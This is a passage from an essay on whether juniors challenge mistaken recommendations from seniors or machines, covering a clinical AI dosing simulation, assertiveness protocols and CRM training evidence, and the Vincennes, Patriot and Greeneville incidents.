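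The nurse also had no authority over the physicians and spoke after they had committed themselves, so her endorsement is a poor test of a senior's. A consultant who had approved the dose before the junior arrived would have more influence and be harder to contradict. Every trial also included the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether physicians would have resisted the nurse more easily without it.

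A senior's prior endorsement may also close the juniors' usual route of escalation. Festor's juniors could ask for a senior opinion because no senior had given one yet. If the consultant had already approved the AI's dose, the same request would challenge that decision, either by asking the consultant to reconsider or by going over the consultant's head. In the simulation, requests for help raised the share of unsafe advice that juniors stopped or escalated, from 79 to 94 per cent. Closing that route could lower the share by up to 15 percentage points, even if the consultant's approval persuaded nobody.

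The experiment did not test that inference, which also assumes that the consultant's approval was a poor check. A consultant who had examined the patient first would usually have caught an extreme dose, so the junior would have seen fewer of them. A consultant who only copies the machine's recommendation catches no errors, but their approval still makes the junior's request for help look like a challenge.

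Among the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking recordings, those who saw an unsafe recommendation looked at the AI's screen more than those who saw a safe one. They noticed something odd about the advice but did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. A senior who reviews an AI's output in the same way could endorse it after a long look at the screen without checking any independent evidence.

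### The experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether agreement makes a recommendation harder to question, researchers would have to vary the machine and the senior separately. The simplest design has four groups of juniors who all receive the same wrong recommendation. For half of them it comes from an AI system, and for the other half from a colleague of equal rank. In each half, a senior with real authority over the juniors has endorsed the recommendation for some participants and has not seen it for the rest. The researchers then count how many juniors object. With invented results, the table might look like this:

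| Share of juniors who object | No senior endorsement | Senior has endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from a colleague | 80% | 50% |
| Recommendation from an AI | 70% | ? |

The missing figure would distinguish between the arguments. At 50 per cent, the machine would add nothing once a senior had endorsed the recommendation. At 40 per cent, a machine-backed recommendation would be harder to question than either kind alone, but only because the two effects add up: the AI costs 10 points and the senior 30. At 25 per cent, the combination would have an extra effect of its own:

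*(25 − 50) − (70 − 80) = −15 points*

A figure of 60 per cent would support the opposite view, that software makes the senior's endorsement easier to question because juniors can criticise the software, which is more polite than criticising the senior.

Researchers already have most of the methods needed to study this question. Festor's simulation shows how to stage unsafe advice for working professionals, and Fabre's experiment with student pilots used a real captain as the superior. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) presented participants with an employee who could consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and varied which of the two the employee's manager or colleagues usually consulted. That design separates the influence of a superior from that of AI, but it concerns a superior's habits rather than endorsement of a particular answer.

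The experiment would also need some correct recommendations. Otherwise, a group that objected to everything would look like the best one. In Lu's experiments, greater readiness to reject bad advice also led people to reject good advice. Asking juniors for a private answer before the public one would distinguish those who were persuaded from those who disagreed but stayed silent. Some juniors should be told that the senior examined the evidence before seeing the AI's answer, and others that the senior only approved it. If both groups defer equally, juniors are treating approval of the AI's answer as if it were an independent judgment.

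The main obstacle is probably sample size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the extra 15-point effect in the example, researchers would need about 280 juniors in each group, or more than 1,100 in all, if each faced one wrong recommendation. The Festor study had 38 physicians. Giving each junior several scenarios would reduce the number needed, but juniors who caught one planted error would look for the next. An online experiment could easily recruit enough people, but it would not test this question properly, because a senior whom participants have never met has little power over them.

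## What do assertiveness protocols prescribe, and does training in them work?

Assertiveness protocols give junior crew members words for raising a concern and a next step if nobody acts on it. People who train in them usually view speaking up more favorably afterwards, and in many studies they speak up more often. Researchers have not shown that the training prevents accidents. Some rules require the senior to act on a junior's call, so the junior doesn't have to persuade them, but airline crews widely disregard the best known of these, the go-around rule.

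### From a question to taking control

Most protocols are forms of graded assertiveness, a fixed sequence of increasingly direct statements that ends in action. *Order in the Cockpit* (Pope, 1988) describes a situation in which a first officer might need one. A captain is flying an instrument approach in low cloud. The gauges show the aircraft drifting away from the runway's centreline and sinking below the glide slope, the correct path of descent. The captain looks normal and attentive but does not correct either deviation.

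The table applies four protocols to this approach. The lines are invented, apart from the set phrases of CUS and Pope's "I've got it".

| Protocol | Step | What the first officer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry, advocacy and assertion | Inquiry | "What does your glide slope show?" |
| | Advocacy | "Mine shows us low and off the centreline. I think we should go around." |
| | Assertion | "We're still low, and I haven't heard a reason to continue. We need to go around." |
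| PACE | Probe | "Captain, we're below the glide slope. Are you correcting?" |
| | Alert | "We're two dots low and still sinking." |
| | Challenge | "Captain, this approach isn't safe. Go around." |
| | Emergency | "Go around now or we'll hit the ground." The first officer takes control if this fails. |
| CUS | Concerned | "I'm concerned that we're so low." |
| | Uncomfortable | "I'm uncomfortable continuing in cloud." |
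| | Safety | "This is a safety issue. We need to go around." |
| Two-challenge rule | First challenge | "Captain, we're below the glide slope." |
| | Second challenge | "Captain, two dots low. Are you correcting?" |
| | Action | "I've got it." |

Early airline CRM courses taught inquiry and advocacy, and the FAA's guidance to airlines groups them with assertion. In an inquiry, the speaker asks for information that might settle the doubt, since the captain may have a good reason for what looks like a mistake. In advocacy, the speaker reports a fact and proposes an action. Assertion means holding to that proposal until the captain acts or gives a reason that answers it. At Lubbock, the first officer meant "Should I go around?" as advocacy but phrased it as an inquiry, so the captain could dismiss it with one word. Advocacy would have included the airspeed, which the captain had not been watching.

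PACE stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Captain, I have a concern…* (2018) traces it to medicine, where nurses needed a way around differences in power, but a pilot on the forum thread *Graded Assertiveness Training Models* credits Besco. Besco is the more likely source, because he had already complained in a 1990 paper on incapacitation that copilots had no accepted procedure for taking over.

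The maritime article gives an example of a probe. A ship was in a winding channel that curved to port, but the local pilot directing the ship ordered the rudder to starboard. The third officer pointed out that the channel went to port and asked why he was steering to starboard. The pilot checked the rudder indicator, looked out of the window, reversed the order and thanked the officer. This was a question, like the first officer's "that don't seem right, does it?" on Air Florida 90, but it named the discrepancy and gave the pilot something to check.

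Working through graded steps takes time. The Lubbock aircraft hit the ground less than a minute after the first stall warning, and a first officer who began with a gentle probe and waited for a reply at each step could have used up most of that time. The sequence therefore makes sense only if juniors may start at whichever step fits the danger.

CUS stands for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety". The forum user understood that some airlines taught it, while Qantas had moved from a four-step sequence of its own to a five-step one. He guessed that there were almost as many versions as airlines.

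A junior can use CUS without being able to say exactly what is wrong. According to OPSGROUP's *How many pilots can stick their hand up*, one major airline encourages its pilots, especially first officers, to say "Captain, I am uncomfortable" when they no longer understand what the other pilot is doing. Out of context, this sounds like mitigated speech, and a captain who hasn't learned the phrase may take it only as a sign of nerves. If both pilots have learned it, they know that it calls for an explanation.

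### The two-challenge rule and the captain who answers

Under a two-challenge rule, a junior may, or must, take the next step after a colleague ignores a concern twice. United Airlines wrote a version that most crews had adopted by 1988, according to Pope. It was meant to detect incapacitation, which crew members were to suspect when a colleague "does not respond appropriately to two verbal communications". One unanswered communication was enough if the aircraft had departed significantly from a standard procedure or flight path. Most flight managers added a sentence telling the pilot who was not flying to take control if the flight was about to become unsafe.

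This rule treats silence as a symptom, and the company has decided in advance what the first officer should do about it.

The US Army's version works the same way. In the Army's *Crew Coordination Saved the Day*, a pilot recalls asking a crewmate twice whether he had seen a helicopter, then taking the controls after getting no response. The two had discussed the rule thoroughly when they first flew together. The pilot valued it as a guard against incapacitation and, "more practically", as a way to avoid hitting things. The junior doesn't need to know whether a silent crewmate is ill or merely distracted.

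The rule is much less clear when the captain is well but won't cooperate. In another of Pope's examples, a captain in level flight turns 20 degrees off course and climbs 700 feet without explanation. The first officer asks, "Are you all right, sir?" and gets a sneering "Of course!" He asks whether the captain knows they are off course, tries again, and gets an obscene gesture. Pope expects that if the first officer now took the controls, the two would fight over them and probably crash.

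Flight managers therefore softened the added sentence for captains who were not ill, so that the first officer "shall be prepared to assume command". The first officer could then ask more questions, or move as if to take control without taking it. This lowers the risk of a struggle, but the first officer again has to judge whether to overrule the captain, a judgment the original wording had largely removed.

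Pope counts a captain's response as appropriate, even if it is rude or shouted, as long as the captain explains the purpose of the deviation or returns to the correct path. By this test, the captains' replies of "no" at Lubbock and "Oh, yes" at Tenerife were inadequate. But a junior who trusts the captain may well take a firm answer as sufficient.

Taking control can go wrong even when the captain is ill. Pope describes a captain who recovers just as the first officer reaches for the controls, remembers perfectly centred instruments and has no memory of being questioned. He recommends that crews practise such cases in a simulator, so that one pilot will know to let go of the controls. He also thinks the first question should normally be enough to get the crew talking again, and cites a 1981 NASA study in which crews that more often acknowledged one another's remarks made fewer errors. The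 study found a correlation, which may arise because good crews do both.

First officers may hesitate even where the rule is clear. A former naval aviator writes in Global Aerospace's *My Aircraft!* that around an aircraft carrier he would take control "without hesitation" if the other pilot did not correct a deviation he had called out. At an airline, he says, it is "a bit taboo" for a first officer to take the controls from a captain. This is one pilot's experience, but he had worked in both settings, so his personality cannot explain the difference.

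A railway accident suggests that people who have the means to intervene may not do so if they have not practised. *Safety behaviours* (2019), a handbook from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, describes a train that derailed at high speed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003 after the driver had a heart attack. The guard could have stopped the train with the emergency brake but did nothing, and the driver and six passengers died. Investigators partly blamed a steep authority gradient, since many guards testified that they were reluctant to question drivers because they feared reprisal. But the railway had also failed to give guards refresher training on runaway trains, and had given neither guards nor drivers any equivalent of CRM training. We cannot tell from this case which of these failures mattered more.

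### Calls that need no argument

Some rules replace persuasion with a call that others must obey, and the main example in airline flying is the go-around call. Airlines set conditions for a stable approach, such as the right speed, descent path and flap setting by a certain height above the runway. If the aircraft does not meet them, the crew must go around. At many airlines either pilot may make the call, the pilot flying must comply, and any discussion waits until the aircraft has climbed away. In Pope's example, the first officer would say "Unstable, go around", and the captain would have to comply.

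In the earlier inequality, *q × h × B > C*, a binding call should raise *h*, the chance that the senior will act, almost to 1. It should also lower *C*, the personal harm from speaking up, because the junior is enforcing the company's decision and many airlines promise not to penalise anyone for going around. The junior also needs less confidence that the danger is real, since the rule depends on speed and height, which both pilots can read from their instruments.

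In practice, crews seldom follow the rule. By the airline industry's usual figure, only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. This rough average covers small breaches as well as dangerous ones, but even if it were far off, the gap between rule and practice would still be wide.

Deference by first officers cannot be the main reason that about 97 per cent of unstable approaches continue, because every one of these flights has a captain who can go around without anyone's permission. More likely, crews come to think the rule is stricter than it needs to be because most such approaches still end in a safe landing. A go-around also uses extra fuel and time.

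But the captains' habit makes the first officer's position harder. Under the rule, a first officer who calls "go around" is following routine. If captains almost never do it themselves, the call becomes unusual and may seem like criticism. At Lubbock, the first officer knew that she should go around but still asked for permission. The rule could have protected her only if she had expected the captain to treat her call as binding.

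"Knock it off" is the equivalent call in American military flying. Anyone in a training engagement, whatever their rank, may use it when they see a danger. If a junior pilot in a practice dogfight loses sight of another aircraft and says "Knock it off", everyone stops manoeuvring, acknowledges the call and makes sure the aircraft are safely apart. The leader cannot keep the fight going by replying that he has everyone in sight. The pilots discuss the reason for the call afterwards.

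Both calls work only if stopping is safer than continuing. An aircraft that goes around can usually try again, and pilots can repeat a practice dogfight. A crew that is short of fuel or under fire may not have a safe way to stop, and then someone has to weigh the risks and decide.

### What CRM courses change

Evaluators often judge training on D. L. Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether trainees like the course, whether they learn from it, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation performs better, which in aviation mainly means fewer accidents. Each level is harder to measure than the one before, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a first officer can enjoy a course and agree that juniors should speak up, but still say nothing to the captain the following week.

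*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) applied this framework to 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. It found that trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the intended direction. An update, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), reviewed 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, both between and within industries.

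O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) then combined the results of 16 studies statistically. In *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, they report that trainees gave the courses an average of 4 out of 5. The training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations:

*d = (trained average − untrained average) ÷ standard deviation*

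By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. At 0.8, the average trained person scores higher than about 79 per cent of untrained people, if the scores follow a normal distribution.

The meta-analysis looks more favourable than the 2006 review, but it included only studies that met its criteria. O'Connor and colleagues urged researchers to report enough data for others to calculate effect sizes. If researchers with disappointing results tended to report less data, the meta-analysis's average effect size would be too high.

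CRM training can also have a large effect on behaviour without making first officers challenge captains more often, because assertiveness is only one of the skills it teaches, and one of seven in the US Navy's version. A crew can improve its overall score by briefing better and sharing out work, even if the first officer still only hints at concerns. The cockpit recordings described earlier are inconclusive, since crews voiced fewer concerns after 1981 but also listened better.

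The effect on accidents remains unknown. *Does crew resource management training work* could not determine whether the training had improved safety, and the 2008 meta-analysis measured only reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour.

American accident figures show why this is so hard to establish. *Human Factors* (1997), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, examined 169 accidents at the ten largest airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30 per cent of them, and in about 15 accidents the crew had failed to apply CRM principles. That is about six every five years. If better training halved the rate, about three would be expected in the next five years. Even without any improvement, chance would produce three or fewer about 17 per cent of the time. Aircraft, air traffic control and warning systems were also improving, so a real fall would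 not prove that CRM was responsible.

One of the auditors' cases also shows the limits of a graded sequence. In 1994 a captain who was monitoring an approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, became disoriented in poor visibility and ordered, "down, push it down". The aircraft was in windshear, a sudden change in wind. The first officer, who was flying, obeyed, and the crash killed 37 people. A rule about taking the controls would not have helped because the first officer already had them. He needed to refuse the order at once and had no time to probe, alert and challenge.

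### Practice and lectures

The same audit found that airlines taught CRM in very different ways. All of them covered it in the classroom, but the traditional rules did not require them to connect it with flying. A newer scheme, the Advanced Qualification Program, required airlines to build CRM into every part of training and to test it along with technical skills. For example, a pilot who changes altitude announces the new figure and keeps pointing at the indicator until the other pilot points at it too and repeats the figure. Drills like this make checking the captain an ordinary part of the job, so a first officer who notices a wrong altitude already has an occasion to mention it.

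Some experimental evidence supports teaching assertiveness through practice. Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker compared training methods in the 1990s and found that people became more assertive in a team task when they had practised and received feedback. Lectures and demonstrations had little effect on their behaviour. This makes sense if a junior's difficulty is finding the words under pressure, since a lecture gives no practice in contradicting someone.

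After the Lubbock accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require role-playing or simulator exercises in CRM courses, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. First officers would practise voicing concerns assertively, and captains would practise leading in a way that supports this. The first officer at Lubbock already knew the go-around policy, so more instruction on it would probably not have helped her.

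### Speaking up in hospital simulations

Medical versions of the two-challenge rule often use "advocacy-inquiry", in which the junior states an observation and then asks for the senior's reasoning, as in "The blood pressure is falling. How do you want to treat it?" Researchers have tested assertiveness protocols more directly in medicine than in aviation, because they can have an actor or a colleague make a planned mistake and count who objects. In 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the two-challenge rule to trainee anaesthetists between two simulated cases, and the trainees challenged their seniors more effectively in the second. But the study compared the same trainees before and after the lesson, and they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for by the second case.

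*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, found two studies in which interns and residents spoke up more after training. In three others, more participants *felt able* to speak up afterwards, which is weaker evidence.

In a later randomised experiment, Raemer and colleagues (2016) assigned practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who had taken the workshop first did not challenge their colleagues' mistakes significantly more than those who had not. Random assignment makes this a stronger test than a before-and-after comparison. The participants were fully qualified, so they may have had settled habits that a short workshop could not change. The result casts doubt on brief workshops for experienced doctors, but trainees who practise repeatedly might still benefit.

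Research on nurses is somewhat more encouraging. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) combined 11 studies of training in how to respond to medical errors. Nurses spoke up significantly more after training, although their attitudes and confidence did not improve significantly. A script may therefore help people who are still nervous, because they don't have to work out what to say. Structured content, several teaching methods and enough time were important to the training's success. Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022) had begun their own review by noting limited evidence that such programmes changed nurses' behaviour or made patients safer.

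Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure speaking up. In *Speaking up to prevent harm*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie reviewed 48 articles on safety voice and noted that the field relies heavily on surveys and interviews. In an anonymous survey, people may exaggerate how readily they speak up, because they feel they ought to and their answers have no consequences for them. Training could increase the exaggeration by teaching them which answer is right.

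A fair experiment also has to separate learning about a hazard from learning to speak up about it. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *U Can't Touch This*, designed one for hospital hygiene. Anaesthesia teams put a mannequin to sleep twice while a doctor working with the researchers deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between rounds, two groups learned about hygiene, and one of them also practised a simple method for speaking up. Any extra improvement in that group would come from the speaking-up lesson.

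Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, conclude from earlier reviews that the gains from assertiveness training in healthcare are modest, uneven and hard to sustain. They also interviewed 17 health professionals in Dubai. Some described speaking up as a matter of loyalty or conscience, but others, mainly residents, described it as a threat to their professional survival. A communication course teaches the residents how to object but doesn't make objecting safer.

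### Should the junior carry the burden?

Protocols such as PACE and CUS require the person with less power to take the risk. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises simulation research for concentrating on making subordinates braver, at great personal cost to them, and neglecting what leaders do to keep them silent. For this study, senior obstetricians joined simulated cases and deliberately made errors of judgement or behaved unprofessionally at five scripted moments. The other participants did not know that the seniors were acting. Twelve of the seniors then discussed in interviews how leaders encourage or discourage a challenge. These seniors had seen colleagues hesitate over mistakes that the seniors knew were real, which a leader rarely gets to see on a ward.

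The best evidence that a leader's behaviour affects whether people speak up is a randomised trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014). A surgeon either encouraged or discouraged medical students from speaking up before they assisted him in a simulated operation. When he later gave an instruction that was clearly wrong, the encouraged students objected far more often. The students had no special training, so the surgeon's behaviour alone made the difference. But the trial had no neutral group, so it cannot separate the effect of encouragement from that of discouragement. The students were also new to the surgeon and did not depend on him for their next job.

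A larger experiment outside medicine showed that encouragement has limits. In *The sounds of safety silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), 404 people watched a research assistant prepare to walk across a raised plank that seemed too weak. The researchers tried making the hazard more obvious, making participants' responsibility clearer and encouraging them to speak. These measures worked only at particular stages of the hazard, and only on people who were already concerned. They increased statements and questions about the facts more than direct appeals to stop. This supports the earlier point that an invitation to object does little for a junior who trusts the senior's judgement.

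Asking leaders to express their support is also not enough. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two programmes that used videos of senior staff. In one, senior doctors recalled struggling to be assertive as interns. Interns who had completed the training felt more positive about speaking up to seniors than those who had not yet had it, but they did no better in exercises with actors playing patients. In the other, senior staff told nurses that they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses' survey scores and self-reported behaviour both improved, but they had also discussed obstacles and drawn up action plans, so the videos may not have been responsible. Nurse managers interviewed for *The ideal-reality gap* (2026) also thought verbal encouragement was not enough without training, safeguards and support from managers.

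Leaders may need to practise receiving concerns, just as juniors practise raising them. Jones (2021) notes that acting on a concern takes "hearer courage" too, and that researchers have paid little attention to the people who receive concerns. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* (2023), which analysed discussions after simulated patient discharges, recommends training both sides equally. Receivers would practise controlling their emotions and listening to understand the problem before they reply or try to fix it. This recommendation is based on what participants said, and the study did not test whether such training works.

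A hospital can also give juniors a way to raise concerns that doesn't depend on the senior in front of them. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025) describes a nursing project that introduced a simple chart of whom to contact when a concern goes unanswered, on the view that communication training alone is insufficient. Staff who answered the survey found the chart useful, but the survey was voluntary, and some staff remained reluctant to come forward even though the hospital had taken a strong stand against retaliation.

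Juniors still need training, because a captain who is concentrating on a landing cannot respond to a danger that nobody mentions, and some captains will never be approachable. The stronger version of the objection is that a protocol should place a duty on both people. PACE and CUS specify only what the junior says, whereas a go-around rule also specifies how the captain must respond. Where no such rule applies, an airline could at least require the captain to give a reason for refusing. At Lubbock, the captain would then have had to explain why it was safe to continue after a stall warning, which he could hardly have done without looking at the airspeed.

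## How does a military staff differ from a cockpit?

A watch officer at a headquarters is usually less able than a first officer to stop a senior's mistake. The watch officer rarely sees the evidence first-hand and may have to raise a doubt through several people, and disobeying a lawful order is an offence. But a staff often has more time and can sometimes postpone a decision safely. No study appears to have compared the two settings directly, so this is an inference from how each one works.

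| | Airline cockpit | Ship or missile crew in combat | Headquarters staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a mistake | The crew and passengers | The crew or strangers | Usually people far away |
| Evidence | Instruments both pilots can see | Each person's own console and spoken reports | Processed images, reports and labels |
| People between doubt and decision | None | Often several | Often several, sometimes in other buildings |
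| Time | Seconds to an hour | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to days |
| Duty to obey | Company rules and aviation law | Military law | Military law |
| Safe default | Usually a go-around | Often none | Often delay |

A captain has a personal reason to listen to warnings, because ignoring a good one may kill everyone on board. That shared danger did not save the KLM crew at Tenerife, but the colonel who approves an attack on a trawler doesn't face it at all. In combat, shared danger can also make a ship's crew less willing to listen to someone who questions an attack, because they may die if they wrongly hold fire, whereas a mistaken attack kills strangers.

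A first officer who thinks the speed is low can point to a gauge, and the captain can check it in a second. The watch officer's evidence is an hour of movement on a display, and the colonel may have seen only one image and a label. The doubt may also have to travel. If each person in between passes on 80 per cent of the concerns they hear, the chance that a concern arrives is

*0.8ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of people in between. It is 80 per cent with one, 51 per cent with three and 33 per cent with five. The figure of 80 per cent is invented, and real intermediaries may also soften the message.

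CRM assumes that people work as a team, but a military staff doesn't always work as one. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American review of research for the military, defines a team by its members' dependence on one another. This definition excludes people who separately send information to a superior officer and receive separate orders. In a headquarters that works this way, a watch officer may never meet the analyst who examined the same vessel, so neither learns that the other had doubts.

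The best-documented military accidents involve crews in combat or at sea. These crews resemble a cockpit crew more than the colonel's headquarters does, so applying their lessons to a staff is an extrapolation.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired less than four minutes after he learned of the aircraft.

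The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the radar tracks recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily to about 13,000 feet. It was sending only a type of identification code that airliners use, though military aircraft can send it too. Yet in the last minute or so the captain heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Several of the crew later remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only as it fell after the missiles hit.

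The F-14 label began with one operator, who picked up a military code and matched it to the airliner. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport while the airliner flew on. He announced an F-14, and a colleague added the label to the shared screens. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, called the result a "positive, authoritative identification". The screens did not show that the label came from one operator's mistake.

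One officer did object. Two or three minutes before the launch, he saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and told Rogers and the captain's air-warfare adviser that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. According to Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

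The officer had already spoken up directly, so a rule requiring him to do so would have added little. He could tell from the gesture that the captain had heard him, but not whether anyone would check. Under a two-challenge rule he would have tried again, perhaps with the detail that mattered: "It's at 9,000 feet and still climbing." Rogers could have checked that against the reports of a descent, though it is impossible to know whether he would have.

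The officer also worked under local instructions that required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist later moved to correct. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker until somebody proved otherwise. By contrast, a go-around rule requires pilots to break off an approach if they doubt it is safe.

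Rogers relied on his adviser rather than deferring to the machine. He was watching the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the adviser as Lustig. Lustig relied on petty officers he had worked with and, in his words, had "no reason to doubt them". A glance at his own console would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. Three other crew members also believed that it was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

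The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the Aegis data. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, because senior people trusted their juniors' spoken reports over correct data. Deference to rank also explains little. The petty officer who reported the descent had taken a leading role because he thought the officer in charge of his section was inexperienced and weak, so the authority gradient was inverted.

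The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given how little time was left. Both were American commanders judging an American crew, and the investigation found no one culpable.

The computer may have contributed more than the investigators acknowledged. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the US Navy's history office, explains that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a Navy jet far away. Rogers asked about the old number and was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The investigation ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships and suggested that stress had distorted what the crew perceived. But its own timeline shows that an operator briefly selected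 the old number and found an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots. Cox's explanation deserves more weight than the investigation gave it, because some of the crew remembered a speed of 445 or 450 knots when the airliner was flying at about 380.

### What the other ship saw

A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles away. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian airliner and recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing them. Their doubt seems to have gone no further than that officer.

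The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, also judged the aircraft to be an airliner, according to Cox. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it a better picture. By then the Vincennes had orders to take tactical control of his ship, so Rogers was in effect his superior for the engagement. Of everyone involved, Carlson was in the position most like the watch officer's, since he doubted a judgement that seemed to rest on both a senior officer's view and a better radar.

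Cox attributes Carlson's silence to the machine and doesn't mention rank. But Carlson was wrong about the machine, since the Aegis data supported his view. The case also depends on Cox's account. The US Department of Defense report records only that Carlson judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because an F-14 could do little against ships, so he may have been less sure that it was an airliner than Cox suggests.

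Rogers had his own superior's agreement as well. His crew told the commander of the American task force that an F-14 was approaching and that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander told them to warn the aircraft first, and agreed to the engagement. He could not check the identification in the time available, so his agreement, like the colonel's copied approval, carried authority but added almost no evidence.

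### The Patriot shootings of 2003

People did follow a machine's mistake in the Iraq war of 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen. The better-documented case is that of a British Tornado, shot down on 22 March as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

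The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew saw its symbol coming straight at them. The classification criteria covered missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The Tornado also didn't answer an electronic query that should have identified it as friendly, probably because its equipment had lost power without any warning to its aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if it had been a missile.

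Higher commanders were hardly involved. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider view of the friendly aircraft around them. The inquiry found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

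The National Academies review cites five conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system, which Boardman and Butcher set out for a NATO working group in 2019. A person needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The Patriot crew could decide not to fire, but they had little to base a refusal on because they had little time, a poor picture of the airspace and no training in recognising false alarms.

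A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Even a very accurate classifier will raise many false alarms at that ratio. If it recognises all nine missiles and wrongly labels a fraction *f* of the sorties, the share of its missile labels that are correct is

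*9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × f)*

About 69 per cent of the labels are correct if there is one false label in every 10,000 sorties, but only 18 per cent are if there is one in every 1,000. These error rates are invented, but they show why an operator needs to know how many friendly aircraft are in the area as well as how good the software is.

In the Tornado case, the crew deferred to the machine as the Army had taught them to. The Army had in effect endorsed the system's classifications before anyone saw them, so an operator who doubted the symbol would have had to go against the training as well as the software. Because the British summary mentions no disagreement within the crew, the case cannot show whether rank kept anyone quiet.

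*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify and engage targets automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy had several trained sailors help identify each aircraft and taught them that parts of the system could fail. In some of the Patriot incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so based on a wrong identification. The Vincennes case shows that preferring human judgement doesn't by itself prevent errors, since the additional people may repeat one another's mistake.

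Aegis displayed a height and a code for Flight 655, and the crew had to work out what they meant. Crowe pointed out that the system could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, so Kahn and colleagues go too far in writing that it identified the flight as a civilian aircraft.

### USS Greeneville, 2001

On 9 February 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville was demonstrating an emergency ascent to 16 civilian visitors off Hawaii when it surfaced beneath the Ehime Maru, a Japanese training ship for fishery students, killing nine people on the ship. The NTSB mainly blamed poor communication among the captain, the officer of the deck, the sonar supervisor and the fire control technician, who used a computer to work out the positions of nearby ships.

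The technician's computer placed the Ehime Maru about 4,000 yards away and approaching, but he did not report it. The captain, Scott Waddle, made a periscope search that was shorter than procedures required and saw no ships. The technician then changed the computer's estimate to about 9,000 yards to fit the result of the captain's search.

The machine's estimate was roughly right, but the junior trusted the senior, who was wrong. The junior may have had a reason other than rank. Looking through a periscope normally gives better evidence of a ship's position than calculating it from sonar, so he may have thought the captain had settled the question. The first officer at Lubbock trusted her captain's refusal in much the same way.

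By changing the estimate, the technician also removed the disagreement. Anyone who checked the screen afterwards would have seen a contact at a safe distance, which seemed to confirm the captain's search. Similarly, if an analyst in a headquarters changes the software's label to match the colonel's view, the next person to look will see a label that appears to support the colonel but only repeats the colonel's judgement. A record of who changed the label, and when, would expose this.

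### Approval before the target appears

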